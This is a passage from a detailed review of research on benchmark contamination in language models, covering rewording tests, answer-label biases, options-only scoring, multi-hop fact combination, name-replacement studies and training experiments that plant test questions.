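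These results are a reason for caution, but they don't refute Hua and colleagues. A benchmark judge usually marks an answer right or wrong, which leaves less room for disagreement than five ratings. Researchers can also give the judge the same instruction for original and reworded questions, so part of the judge's error should cancel out.

Strictness is a bigger problem because it may affect the two sets of replies differently. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, people accepted 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers and the judge accepted 62.1%. The judge sometimes rejected answers that were correct but not specific enough. If rewording a question makes a model's replies less specific, its score from a judge like this will drop even if the replies are still correct.

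*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* takes the majority verdict of three judges from different companies. This helps with errors made by individual judges, but *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging can't remove errors that judges share, such as marking down a correct answer that the reference leaves out. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* found correct answers missing from its references when many models kept giving the same valid synonym.

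### Biases towards particular answers

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied another effect of the answer format, a model's tendency to do better when the correct answer is, say, "Yes" or B. They extended item response theory with a map on which every model and every question has a position:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ + β − d

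Here θ is the model's overall performance, β is how easy the question is, and d is the distance between the model and the question on the map. Questions that the same models get right tend to be close together.

The researchers fitted this to the results of 1,348 models on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Questions with the same correct answer often formed groups. On one task, a model got all 122 "Yes" questions right and all 128 "No" questions wrong, as it would if it always answered "Yes". Rewording the questions would hardly change its score, as with the models that always picked the same option.

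To see how much the scoring contributed, they gave 18 models 2,399 questions from four benchmarks and scored either the option letters or the option texts under the same prompt. The grouping was slightly stronger with letters. They then changed only the labels, keeping the options in the same order. The models chose the same option in 57% of cases and the same label in 19%, so they followed the options more than the labels, but the new labels alone still changed the chosen option in 43% of cases. Many of these models were small, and larger ones may be steadier.

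If a study changes the labels and the wording together, you can't tell which caused a drop. Correcting for label effects afterwards isn't a reliable solution. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated label effects from the letter-based scores, the correlation between the resulting ranking and the one from option texts fell from 0.98 to 0.88 (with one very small model left out).

### Answering without the question

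Rewording a question can't hurt an answer that the model would have picked from the options alone, so the model's score when it sees only the options is a more realistic floor than chance. A model that scores 85% with the questions and 55% without them should lose only about 30 points even if the rewording is incomprehensible.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on samples of three benchmarks with only the answer choices, not the questions. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. One hidden question was about a reaction that gives off heat, and its choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine, as the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. This trick no longer worked when the researchers replaced the engine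 with a gas stove.

Other correct answers took more skill. The models often tried to guess the missing question. When they did this on ARC and chose the right option, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues see this as a sign of useful abilities, but they can't rule out that some models had seen the questions in training. A high score from the options alone therefore does not prove memorisation, but it does limit how far the score can fall when the question is reworded.

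Multiple-choice questions can leave very little room for accuracy to fall. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) tested two models on questions about earlier conversations. They scored about 97% with a full record of the conversation and still scored 81% and 85% with no record, because they could often rule out the wrong options. Removing the record lowered their accuracy by only 12 to 15 points, so a 3-point drop on this test would be a fifth to a quarter of the largest possible drop.

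### Removing the options

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared multiple-choice and open versions of the same questions, using 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They calculated how much the options helped beyond lucky guessing:

E = (M − 1/k) − F × (k − 1)/k

M is the multiple-choice accuracy, F is the accuracy on open questions, and k is the number of options. If a model scores 50% on open questions and 85% with four options, E is 22.5 points.

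Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could reason with the options in view. Among the cases where a reasoning model (one trained to reason before answering) was right with the options and wrong without them, only about 23% were explained by the model choosing the option nearest to its own answer. Part of the gap may come from answer extraction, because the fixed program that graded the open answers could have missed correct ones in an unexpected form.

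A compromise is to have the model reason before it sees the options and then choose a letter immediately. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores obtained this way predicted open-answer performance well. Reasoning models are harder to test this way because most of them reason again once the options appear.

Shuffling the options is a much weaker intervention. Moving 1797 from B to D in the Shelley question will make a model fail if it has memorised the letter, but not if it has memorised the date. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (2024) therefore shuffled the options of a physics exam and also replaced the correct option with "None of the above", so that the models could no longer recognise the right answer.

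### "None of the other answers"

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, turned this replacement into a general test of memorisation. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. They applied this to MMLU and to a private set of Spanish university entrance questions, each in English and Spanish. Every model did worse, with relative losses of 10% to 93%. These are four of the results on MMLU in English:

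| Model | Original | Correct option replaced | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues argue that the new option is unrelated to the question, so a model must understand the subject and reject every other option. They conclude that the models whose accuracy drops most rely most on memorisation.

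The test prevents a model from recognizing the correct option, but not from recalling the answer. A model that has memorized 1797 can rule out 1775, 1812 and 1819 and choose "none of the other answers" from memory alone, so a pass doesn't prove reasoning.

Failing the test doesn't prove memorisation either. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, far below what blind guessing would give, so it must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn in training that such options are rarely correct. If so, the test partly measures a tendency to avoid them.

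*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence of this reluctance. Training Llama 3 8B on questions of this kind raised its accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was correct, and lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was a wrong option. Its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. The option's wording also affected accuracy. GPT-4o mini scored 47.6% with "None of the above" but 37.6% with "Answer not found".

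People also find these questions harder. Tam and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students averaged 61.4% on ordinary questions and 41.8% when "none of the above" was correct, a relative loss of 32%. GPT-4o's loss was about the same. The questions were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but the students' result shows that a loss of this size can occur without contamination.

Some questions also stop making sense after the correct answer is replaced. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. With "a fetus" replaced, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable answer. Tam and colleagues judged only 50% of social science questions and 73% of science and technology questions suitable for the replacement. Sánchez Salido and colleagues mainly removed questions that already had an option such as "all of the above", and kept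 about 95% of MMLU. Unsuitable questions can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3's accuracy still fell from 90.8% to 65.7% in Tam and colleagues' more selective test.

In mathematics the replacement lowers accuracy less, since a model can calculate the answer and find no match among the options. But a wrong calculation may lead to the same choice. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found that GPT-4o sometimes chose "Something else" correctly after faulty reasoning.

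The problem also occurs in newer models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, to rewrite questions so that "none of the above" became correct, and then to answer them. A model could answer the original question correctly, write the new version itself, and still answer that version incorrectly.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues' best evidence for memorisation is that the average loss was larger on the public MMLU (57%) than on the private questions (50%). They also cite larger losses in each test's original language, but their averages show slightly larger losses in the translations. In a later summary, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), they describe the differences between languages as minimal.

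The comparison with private questions suggests that memorisation did not cause most of the loss, because the models still lost half their accuracy on questions that had never been published. Contamination could explain the extra 7 points lost on MMLU, but so could differences in subject and difficulty between the two tests.

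## Questions that describe a thing instead of naming it

An indirect question requires the model to identify the thing described as well as answer the question about it, so it is not a paraphrase of the direct question. A model that answers "In what year was the author of *Frankenstein* born?" incorrectly may lack the fact that Mary Shelley wrote the novel, lack her year of birth, or have both facts and fail to combine them. An accuracy score can't distinguish the last of these failures from the other two.

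### How large a drop to expect

Suppose a model can name the author of 90% of the novels in a test and knows the birth years of 80% of the authors. If knowing one fact makes it no more likely to know the other, the share of questions for which it knows both is

0.90 × 0.80 = 72%

A model that always combines the facts it knows will then score 80% when the questions name the author and 72% when they name only the novel. Ordinary gaps in its knowledge explain the whole 8-point drop, so the drop isn't evidence that the model fails to combine facts.

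More generally,

two-step accuracy = p₁ × p₂ × q

where p₁ is the share of bridge entities that the model identifies, p₂ is the share of facts about them that it knows, and q is the share of known pairs that it combines. If the model had scored only 54%, q would be 0.54/0.72, or 75%.

Multiplying p₁ and p₂ assumes that recalling one fact is independent of recalling the other, which is rarely quite true. Models recall more about famous authors, so a model that can recall one of the two facts is more likely to recall the other. In the example, the model could recall both facts for anywhere from 70% to 80% of the questions. If it could do so for 80%, a score of 72% would mean that it had failed to combine the facts in a tenth of those questions.

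It is safer to calculate q only from items where the model answers both single questions correctly. For each item, the researcher asks the single questions, such as "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" and "In what year was Mary Shelley born?", as well as the indirect question. The single questions should run in the same direction as the indirect one, because a model that can say what Mary Shelley wrote may still fail to name her when given the title. Researchers call this weakness the reversal curse.

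An almost unchanged score, like GPT-4o's on Reddy M and Karmakar's indirect questions, also needs an explanation. According to the formula, accuracy can stay almost the same only if a model identifies almost every bridge entity and combines almost every pair, or if it gains correct answers in some other way, such as from hints the descriptions might contain.

### Right answers that skip the bridge

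Missing facts make a model look worse at combining facts than it is, but it can also look better than it is if it reaches the answer by a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates such shortcuts with a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that combines the facts works out that Johansson was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But a model may link Johansson directly to the United States because the two names appear together in many texts. It may also ignore her and answer "United States" because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

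If a model combines the facts for only 20 of 100 questions but gets another 30 right through shortcuts, it will score 50%, and accuracy alone won't show that it failed to combine the facts for those 30.

To catch guesses, Yang and colleagues asked each question again without the name, as in "the year the person was born". If a model answered both versions correctly, they dropped the question for that model. If it answered correctly without the name but got the full question wrong, the question still counted against it, which may make their scores slightly too low.

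To limit direct links between a question's starting entity and its answer, the researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and kept only questions where the two never appeared in the same document. This control is approximate because most companies don't publish their training data, but the high scores on some question types held up when they extended the check to the whole web with Google Search.

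### The compositionality gap

The best-known early measure of this problem is the compositionality gap, from a 2023 paper by Press and colleagues, who found a substantial gap in several models. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes it as the fraction of two-step questions that a model fails even though it can answer both single-step questions. If we count only items where the model knows both facts, this fraction is 1 − q.

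Yang and colleagues asked questions about celebrities, including some about the capital of a celebrity's country. They searched one public training collection and found the celebrity and the answer together in at least one document for 7,415 of the 8,693 questions (85%), including all 468 about capitals. A shared document doesn't prove that a model took a shortcut, but the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

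Yang and colleagues' own test, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions that passed the document search. They gave it to 41 models in the answer-at-once condition, where a model must answer without writing intermediate steps. The best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, correctly answered only 8.4% and 7.6% of the questions for which they could state both facts. On a comparison set with a similar mix of questions but no controls, average scores were about three times as high.

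The overall scores are misleading, though, because 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge entity:

| Bridge entity | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The other 91 questions have a city or a university as the bridge. GPT-4o would have scored about 45% on an equal mix of country and year questions, so a single score for how well a model combines facts depends heavily on which facts the test contains.

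Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well with countries because facts about a country often appear together in their training data. They also examined the internals of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, and found signs that it identified country bridges more often than year bridges.

The best-controlled evidence in the study comes from OLMo 7B. Its training data is public and in a known order, which made it possible to confirm that the starting entity and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. OLMo correctly answered 13 of the 110 questions for which it could recall both facts at some point in its training. That is a low rate, but direct links between the entity and the answer in the training data can't explain those 13 answers.

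### Combining invented facts

Researchers can exclude direct links more reliably by inventing the facts. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on both facts of every chain. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and the two facts of a chain were in separate documents. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included a two-step question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could practise combining the facts. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 chains.

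The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they did well on the two-step questions when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer at once, they scored no better than chance. Accuracy could have missed slight progress, so the researchers also measured the probability the two open models gave the correct city. It was about the same as the probability they gave a city picked at random from the other answers.

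The result was different when only one of the facts was invented. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about made-up people and real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked who created Nadia's favourite language, relying on what the model already knew about Scala. Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-step questions. If it had combined every known pair, it would have scored about 64%, so it combined something like 31% of them. (This is a rough figure, because it comes from averages over 17 sets of facts and ignores lucky guesses.)

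Memorisation can't explain the correct answers. The researchers invented Nadia, so no document in the original training data connects her with Martin Odersky, who created Scala, and the extra training taught only her choice of language. Llama could get from Nadia to Odersky only through Scala or by guessing, and it scored clearly above the guessing level. Another of the paper's examples, which gives Nadia's country of birth as Finland, is less conclusive because a model might guess the country from her surname, Virtanen, which is common there.

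The chance-level score on fully invented chains is much harder to interpret. Llama combined facts with Nadia, so the score can't mean that these models never do so. The model may have stored the facts in the wrong order. A language model processes text through a stack of layers and can't go back to an earlier one. If the fact about Hay's birthplace sits in an earlier layer than the fact about Russ's marriage, the model will identify Hay too late to look up where Hay was born. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. The researchers also forced the right order by training different layers on different facts, and Llama still failed.

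Balesni and colleagues think the model more likely learned "Hay" as an answer to produce, in a form it couldn't use to look up another fact. Training may also have done too little to make the model combine facts, because each bridge entity appeared in only one two-step question.

Llama did answer some two-step questions about fully invented chains when both facts had appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence that the model combined the two facts, because a document that mentions Russ, Hay and Showing may teach it to associate Russ directly with Showing.

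### Why the second fact matters

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in small models they trained from scratch. They created 40,000 facts about 2,000 made-up entities and included every fact on its own in the training data. They built two-step training questions from 95% of the facts and left the other 5% out of those questions.

At first a model only memorised the two-step questions in its training data. After much more training, it could answer new ones if the second fact had been used in the training questions, whether or not the first fact had. If the second fact had only appeared on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model knew both facts.

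This fits the results with invented facts well. The fact about Nadia was new, but the fact about Scala's creator came from Llama's ordinary training text, where it may have appeared in many combinations. In the chains about Russ and Hay, the second fact in each test question had only appeared on its own.

Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to which layers look up each fact. The lower layers identified the bridge entity correctly, but the second lookup in a two-step question takes place in the upper layers. The upper layers had never learned to look up that fact because, when the model answered a one-step question, the lower layers had already found the answer and the upper layers only had to pass it on.

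The researchers then built models that pass the text through the same layers twice, so that the second pass can use the lookups learned for the first. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% when only the second fact was missing from the two-step training, and to 84% when both facts were missing. With real facts from the database Wikidata, written as ordinary sentences, the figures were 79% and 66%. So a model can know both facts, identify the bridge and still score at chance, for reasons unrelated to whether it memorised the original wording. The original models had only eight layers, though, and large models may also fail for other reasons.

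### Newer models answering at once

A January 2026 test on real facts produced much higher scores than the earlier work. One of its questions asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Many of the questions connect two facts through a number because the two facts are then usually unrelated, which makes a direct link between them unlikely. A model that always gave the most common answer would score less than 5%.

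| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The fall from two steps to three is about what the formula predicts. If Gemini 3 Pro knows all the facts and each link between them succeeds 60% of the time, it should answer 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the three-step questions correctly. The same calculation gives 10% for Opus 4. So the three-step scores don't suggest that longer chains add difficulty beyond the extra link. GPT-4's three-step score is too close to the guessing level to mean much.

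Missing facts probably explain few of the errors. A related model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly, though it did worse than Opus 4 on the two-step ones.

The scores also depend on the prompt. For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, irrelevant filler that allowed more computation before the answer. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro fell to 46% on two-step questions and 18% on three-step questions, and Opus 4 fell to 17% and 5%. A low score when a model must answer immediately may therefore reflect too little computation. The Gemini 3 Pro result is also slightly uncertain because the model's reasoning can't be switched off. The test marked any reply that included reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected.

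Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, compared facts in a model's memory with facts in its prompt. They built chains from Wikidata, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and gave them to open models with reasoning switched off. In the memory condition, they kept only chains for which the model could answer every single question. In the prompt condition, they stated the facts under invented names and mixed them with 16 decoy chains of the same type. These are the ranges for three leading models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron:

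| Steps | Facts in the prompt, invented names | Facts in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 6 | 4–29% | 2–6% |

These models can follow the chain in a two-step question perfectly when given the facts, so much of the difficulty in the memory condition must come from retrieving facts in a form they can use for the next step.

The memory scores may even be too high. Detkov and colleagues removed chains with shortcuts in Wikidata, such as a direct link between a film and the year its director was born. But an article about Steven Spielberg may well mention both *Jaws* and 1946, the year he was born. Unlike Yang and colleagues before them, they didn't search training documents for such pairs.

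Models can struggle to combine facts even when the facts are in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues also gave the models a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connections. The three models could nearly always name a point directly connected to a given one, but they could name a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. This task may be harder because the model has to choose a path itself and rule out points directly connected to the given one.

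Smaller models can fail even on very short prompts. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave models the birth years of three people, stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. Models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained only on general text, mostly scored within 5 points of that, and the best reached about 50%. If the best model guessed whenever it couldn't work out the answer, it worked out only about a quarter of the answers.

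*ImplicitHop* also tested prompts that gave the facts under their real names. Accuracy on six-step chains was 36% to 71% with real names, compared with 4% to 29% with invented ones. Both versions of the prompt contained all the necessary facts, so familiar names seem to help a model even when it doesn't need to recall anything.

### Replacing familiar names with invented ones

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, measured this effect on ordinary prose. They prepared 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects and gave the models the text with the questions. They then made ten altered versions of each text by replacing the names, numbers and dates. They wrote rules to keep each version consistent, so that, for example, the numbers of injured and dead still added up to the total casualties.

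The alterations changed the correct answers to some questions but not others. On reasoning questions whose answers changed, all nine models lost accuracy, by 6.5 to 8.1 points, and every loss was statistically significant. On reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, results ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three of the nine models had a significant loss.

This is roughly what we would expect if the models were using memorized answers. A model that has memorized a date from the original article can give it without reading the text carefully, but that answer is wrong once the date changes. But the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. Answers that stay the same when every name, number and date is replaced are probably of a different kind, such as whether one event came before another, and may be easier to guess.

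The models also lost an average of 5.5 points of accuracy on questions whose changed answer was stated in the text and only had to be copied, compared with 7.2 points on the reasoning questions. Much of the effect therefore appears even when a question requires almost no reasoning. Familiar names may simply make a text easier to read.

Tighidet and colleagues tested for recall more directly by checking how often a wrong answer repeated the real-world fact from the original article. The rates for reasoning questions were only 1.0% to 3.2%. Invented names might have removed the cue that triggers recall, so the researchers also ran a test that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rates were still at most about 3% in the four models they tested.

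These rates seem to be averages over all questions, with questions that had no wrong answers counted as zero, which would make the rates too low. Based on the published counts, the true share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong answers that repeated the real fact could be from 2% to 18%, so simple recall would not explain most of its errors.

The study also published how often individual results changed, from which readers can work out the lost and gained items across all types of question:

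| Model | Original text | Altered text | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% |

Llama's accuracy fell less than Claude's, but more of its results changed. Its gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the small drop is poor evidence that Llama relies less on familiar names.

Changing the numbers in a question can lower accuracy as much as changing the names. On the questions with unchanged answers, OLMo 3 7B Instruct lost 3.8 points when only the names changed, and Qwen3.5 35B lost 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed. If a study replaces everything at once, readers can't tell which replacement caused the drop.

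### Stories with new character names

Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, found a much larger drop with fiction. They replaced the main characters' names in television scripts, films and novels with names from another culture, and tested three models on six tasks. GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying who was speaking in dialogue from series such as *Friends*, with the speaker labels removed, fell from 78.2% to 32.0%. Its scores on the other five tasks fell by 4.0 to 17.2 points.

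Jiang and Ferraro attribute the drops to memorised scripts, which would let a model name the speaker without reasoning about the scene. But the new names also make it harder to use general knowledge of the characters, such as how Joey talks in *Friends*, and this could explain the drops too. Giving the models short descriptions of the characters barely helped, which counts somewhat against this second explanation.

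The replacements may also have made the dialogue confusing. The names listed for the cast of *Friends* are in an order that the paper's appendix elsewhere labels as a gender swap. If the researchers used that list, some of the new names would not have matched the pronouns in the text.

Jiang and Ferraro checked that the questions were still answerable by having three people answer 100 multiple-choice questions with both the original names and the new ones. The scores of the two who had never seen the series changed by +0.9 and −2.7 points, and the score of the one who knew it fell by 7.2. (The main text wrongly gives the largest change as 2.2 points.) Nobody marked a question as unsolvable. But all three saw the original version first, so remembering their earlier answers may have hidden part of any loss.

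The two newcomers didn't know the series, so their results only suggest that the questions still make sense with new names. The participant who knew the series is a fairer comparison for a model trained on the scripts, but one person's loss of about 7 points is too uncertain to compare with GPT-4o's loss of 46. A better check would be to recruit many fans of the series and give each only one version of the dialogue from the speaker task.

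## Training experiments in which the memorised questions are known

Most of the models in the paraphrase studies described earlier had undisclosed training data, so when one of them lost 6 points, nobody could check whether it had memorised the questions. To find out how well a rewording test detects memorisation, researchers need to compare how often accuracy drops in models that were trained on the test questions and in models that were not. If 70% of the models in each group lose accuracy, a drop is not evidence of memorisation.

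### Planting questions in the training data

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models from scratch. They used the same English web text for both models in a pair, but planted extra material in one model's training data, including test questions with their answers. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

The researchers first removed documents that overlapped with the planted material and dropped any test question that already appeared word for word in the web text. They then randomly chose how many times each remaining question would appear, from 0 to 256. They inserted each copy as a separate document between ordinary ones. All the planted material made up 0.08% of the smaller training set.

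With this design, researchers can test both models of a pair on the same questions, or compare one model's accuracy on questions that appeared 64 times in its training with its accuracy on questions that never appeared. Because the repeated questions were chosen at random, the two groups should be about equally hard.

A rewording test could use the second comparison, with the unseen questions as the control. If rewording costs a model 4 points on the unseen questions and 12 on the planted ones, memory tied to the wording accounts for roughly 8 points. (This is only a rough estimate because the planted questions start from a higher score.)

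In the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of the planted text raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set and more effect in the larger model. When the planted text appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained it, but when it appeared only in the last quarter, the model retained more than if the copies had been spread throughout. So a contaminated model can have none of the planted text memorised by the time researchers test it.

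*Memory Dial* (2026) controls memorisation directly with a training setting that increases the pressure to memorise. Accuracy on unseen questions hardly changed between the lowest and highest settings. A good test for memorisation should give a stronger signal as this setting goes up.

### Fine-tuning on reworded questions

An early experiment suggested that rewording a question does very little to stop a model using a memorised answer. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword the questions of three benchmarks until a standard text-matching filter no longer detected them. They then trained Llama 2 models, or CodeLlama for the programming benchmark HumanEval, on the reworded questions and answers for 16 passes and tested them on the original questions.

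| Model and benchmark | Before | After | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.3% | 82.0% | 67% |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 54.8% | 85.9% | 69% |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 14.6% | 86.7% | 84% |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% | 93% |
| CodeLlama 13B, HumanEval | 36.0% | 81.1% | 70% |

The 13-billion-parameter models reached GPT-4's level, then the highest of any model. Models trained on the original wording scored 100%, so the last column is roughly the share of the benefit that remained after the wording changed. For MMLU and GSM8K, the "before" scores come from prompts with five solved examples and the "after" scores from prompts with none, but the gains are much too large for this difference to explain.

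The MMLU figures are for models trained on rewordings of both the questions and the options. When Yang and colleagues reworded only the questions, the models scored 4 to 7 points higher, which suggests that they were partly recognising the options.

These models had not seen the original wording, so they would probably do about as well on another paraphrase. A rewording test would then show almost no drop, even though contamination had raised their scores by 31 to 72 points.

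Even translating a question may not remove the advantage a model gains from having memorised it. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained two models on translations of three benchmarks into seven languages, then tested them in English. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU rose from 63.8% to between 65.3% and 80.6%, depending on the training language. On MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, its score rose from 42.0% to at least 81.7%. On ARC-Challenge, training on Italian raised the score from 60.8% to 79.9%, but training on Korean lowered it to 46.2%, perhaps because Llama 3 8B had translated the questions itself and made mistakes.

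Yao and colleagues used these models to check three existing methods for detecting contamination. One method tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in a shuffled order. It flagged none of the 6 clean cases, but only 3 of the 48 contaminated ones. Another measures how much of the answer options' text a model can reproduce from the question. For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, this figure was 10% before any extra training, 73% after training on the English questions, and only 2% to 5% after training on translations. By this measure, the models trained on translations appeared less contaminated than the model with no extra training.

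Their own method replaces the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. For example, the options for Mary Shelley's year of birth might become 1797, Paris, hydrogen and the Sun. A model that understands the question should find this easier, while one that has memorised all four as correct answers may pick the wrong one. They report that the method exposed the translated contamination. Because the method changes the options instead of the question, it works even when the memory doesn't depend on the question's wording.

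### Pretraining on paraphrases

Wei and colleagues found almost the opposite of the 2023 result. They trained two more models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens that included paraphrased MMLU questions. Each copy of a question was worded differently, so a question with 64 copies appeared in 64 paraphrases. Both models scored at chance on the original questions.

The two experiments differ in several ways:

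| | Yang and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 and 13 billion | 1 and 8 billion |
| When the model saw the questions | At the end, with nothing else | Among 100 billion tokens of other text |
| Exposures per question | 16, always the same paraphrase | Up to 256, each a new paraphrase |
| MMLU accuracy without the questions | 45.3% and 54.8% | 24.9% and 28.0% |
| MMLU accuracy with them | 82.0% and 85.9% | About 25% |

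Model size can't explain much of the difference between the two experiments, because one used a 7-billion-parameter model and the other an 8-billion-parameter model. The number of exposures doesn't explain it well either, because some questions in the Hubble experiment appeared 64 or 256 times. But those exposures were spread thinly across training, and the Hubble timing results show that models forget material that stops appearing. The models in the 2023 experiment were trained on test questions until the last step.

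The low starting scores probably matter as well, because these models may not have learned to answer multiple-choice questions at all. A floor effect is not the reason, since the scores had plenty of room to rise. In a separate evaluation, the clean 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.0% on MMLU after 100 billion tokens, while the same kind of model scored 53.9% after 500 billion. MMLU answers are letters, so a model could link a question about Mary Shelley's birth to 1797 and still be unable to work out that 1797 is option B.

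The planted biographies support this explanation. The same two models also trained on paraphrased biographies of invented people. When given all of a biography except one detail, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the missing detail from a list 89% of the time, compared with 100% for a model trained on exact copies. When given only the person's name, it did better than the model trained on exact copies. This test compared the probabilities of the details, so the models didn't have to choose a letter. Pretraining on paraphrases can therefore teach a model facts that it can recall in a new wording, as Allen-Zhu and Li also found with invented biographies.

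Wei and colleagues suggest instead that a handful of contaminated questions in pretraining is too few to teach the task, so the models only memorise them. Both explanations could be partly right. To find out, researchers could plant the paraphrases in the larger training set for an 8-billion-parameter model, which can handle multiple choice after training on that much text. They could also fine-tune the weaker 8-billion-parameter model on the paraphrases, as in the 2023 experiment.

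The answer format also affected results on WinoGrande, a benchmark in which a model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two words. Some models were trained on questions in a multiple-choice format and then had to fill the gap directly. They did worse on those questions than on questions they had never seen, and worse still when the training data contained more copies of those questions.

### When a memorised answer becomes wrong

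WinoGrande questions come in pairs that differ slightly and have opposite answers. For example, the answer to "The ball didn't fit in the box because the _ was too big" is "ball", but if "big" is changed to "small", the answer is "box". Wei and colleagues added only one question from each pair to the training data and then tested the models on its partner. The models were less accurate on the partners than on unseen questions.

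If a model does worse on planted questions than on unseen ones after the correct answers are changed, that is better evidence of memorisation than a drop after paraphrasing. A model that can't recall an answer after a paraphrase should fall back to the accuracy it would have had without contamination. If the correct answer has changed and the model still gives the old one, it falls below that accuracy. Harder wording can't easily explain this, because the planted and unseen questions come from the same benchmark and the researchers chose at random which ones to plant. The comparison needs questions that the model has definitely not seen, so it is much harder to make with a commercial model.

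### Gains on unseen questions

Contamination can also improve a model's answers to questions that were never in its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues split several benchmarks in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on duplicates of one half. The training examples included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original questions from both halves.

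These are the results for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories such as murder mysteries. The control benchmark, TrueDetective, also consists of mysteries:

| Training examples | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Semantic duplicates (three kinds) | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| Similar texts that aren't duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6% | 25.1–26.7% |

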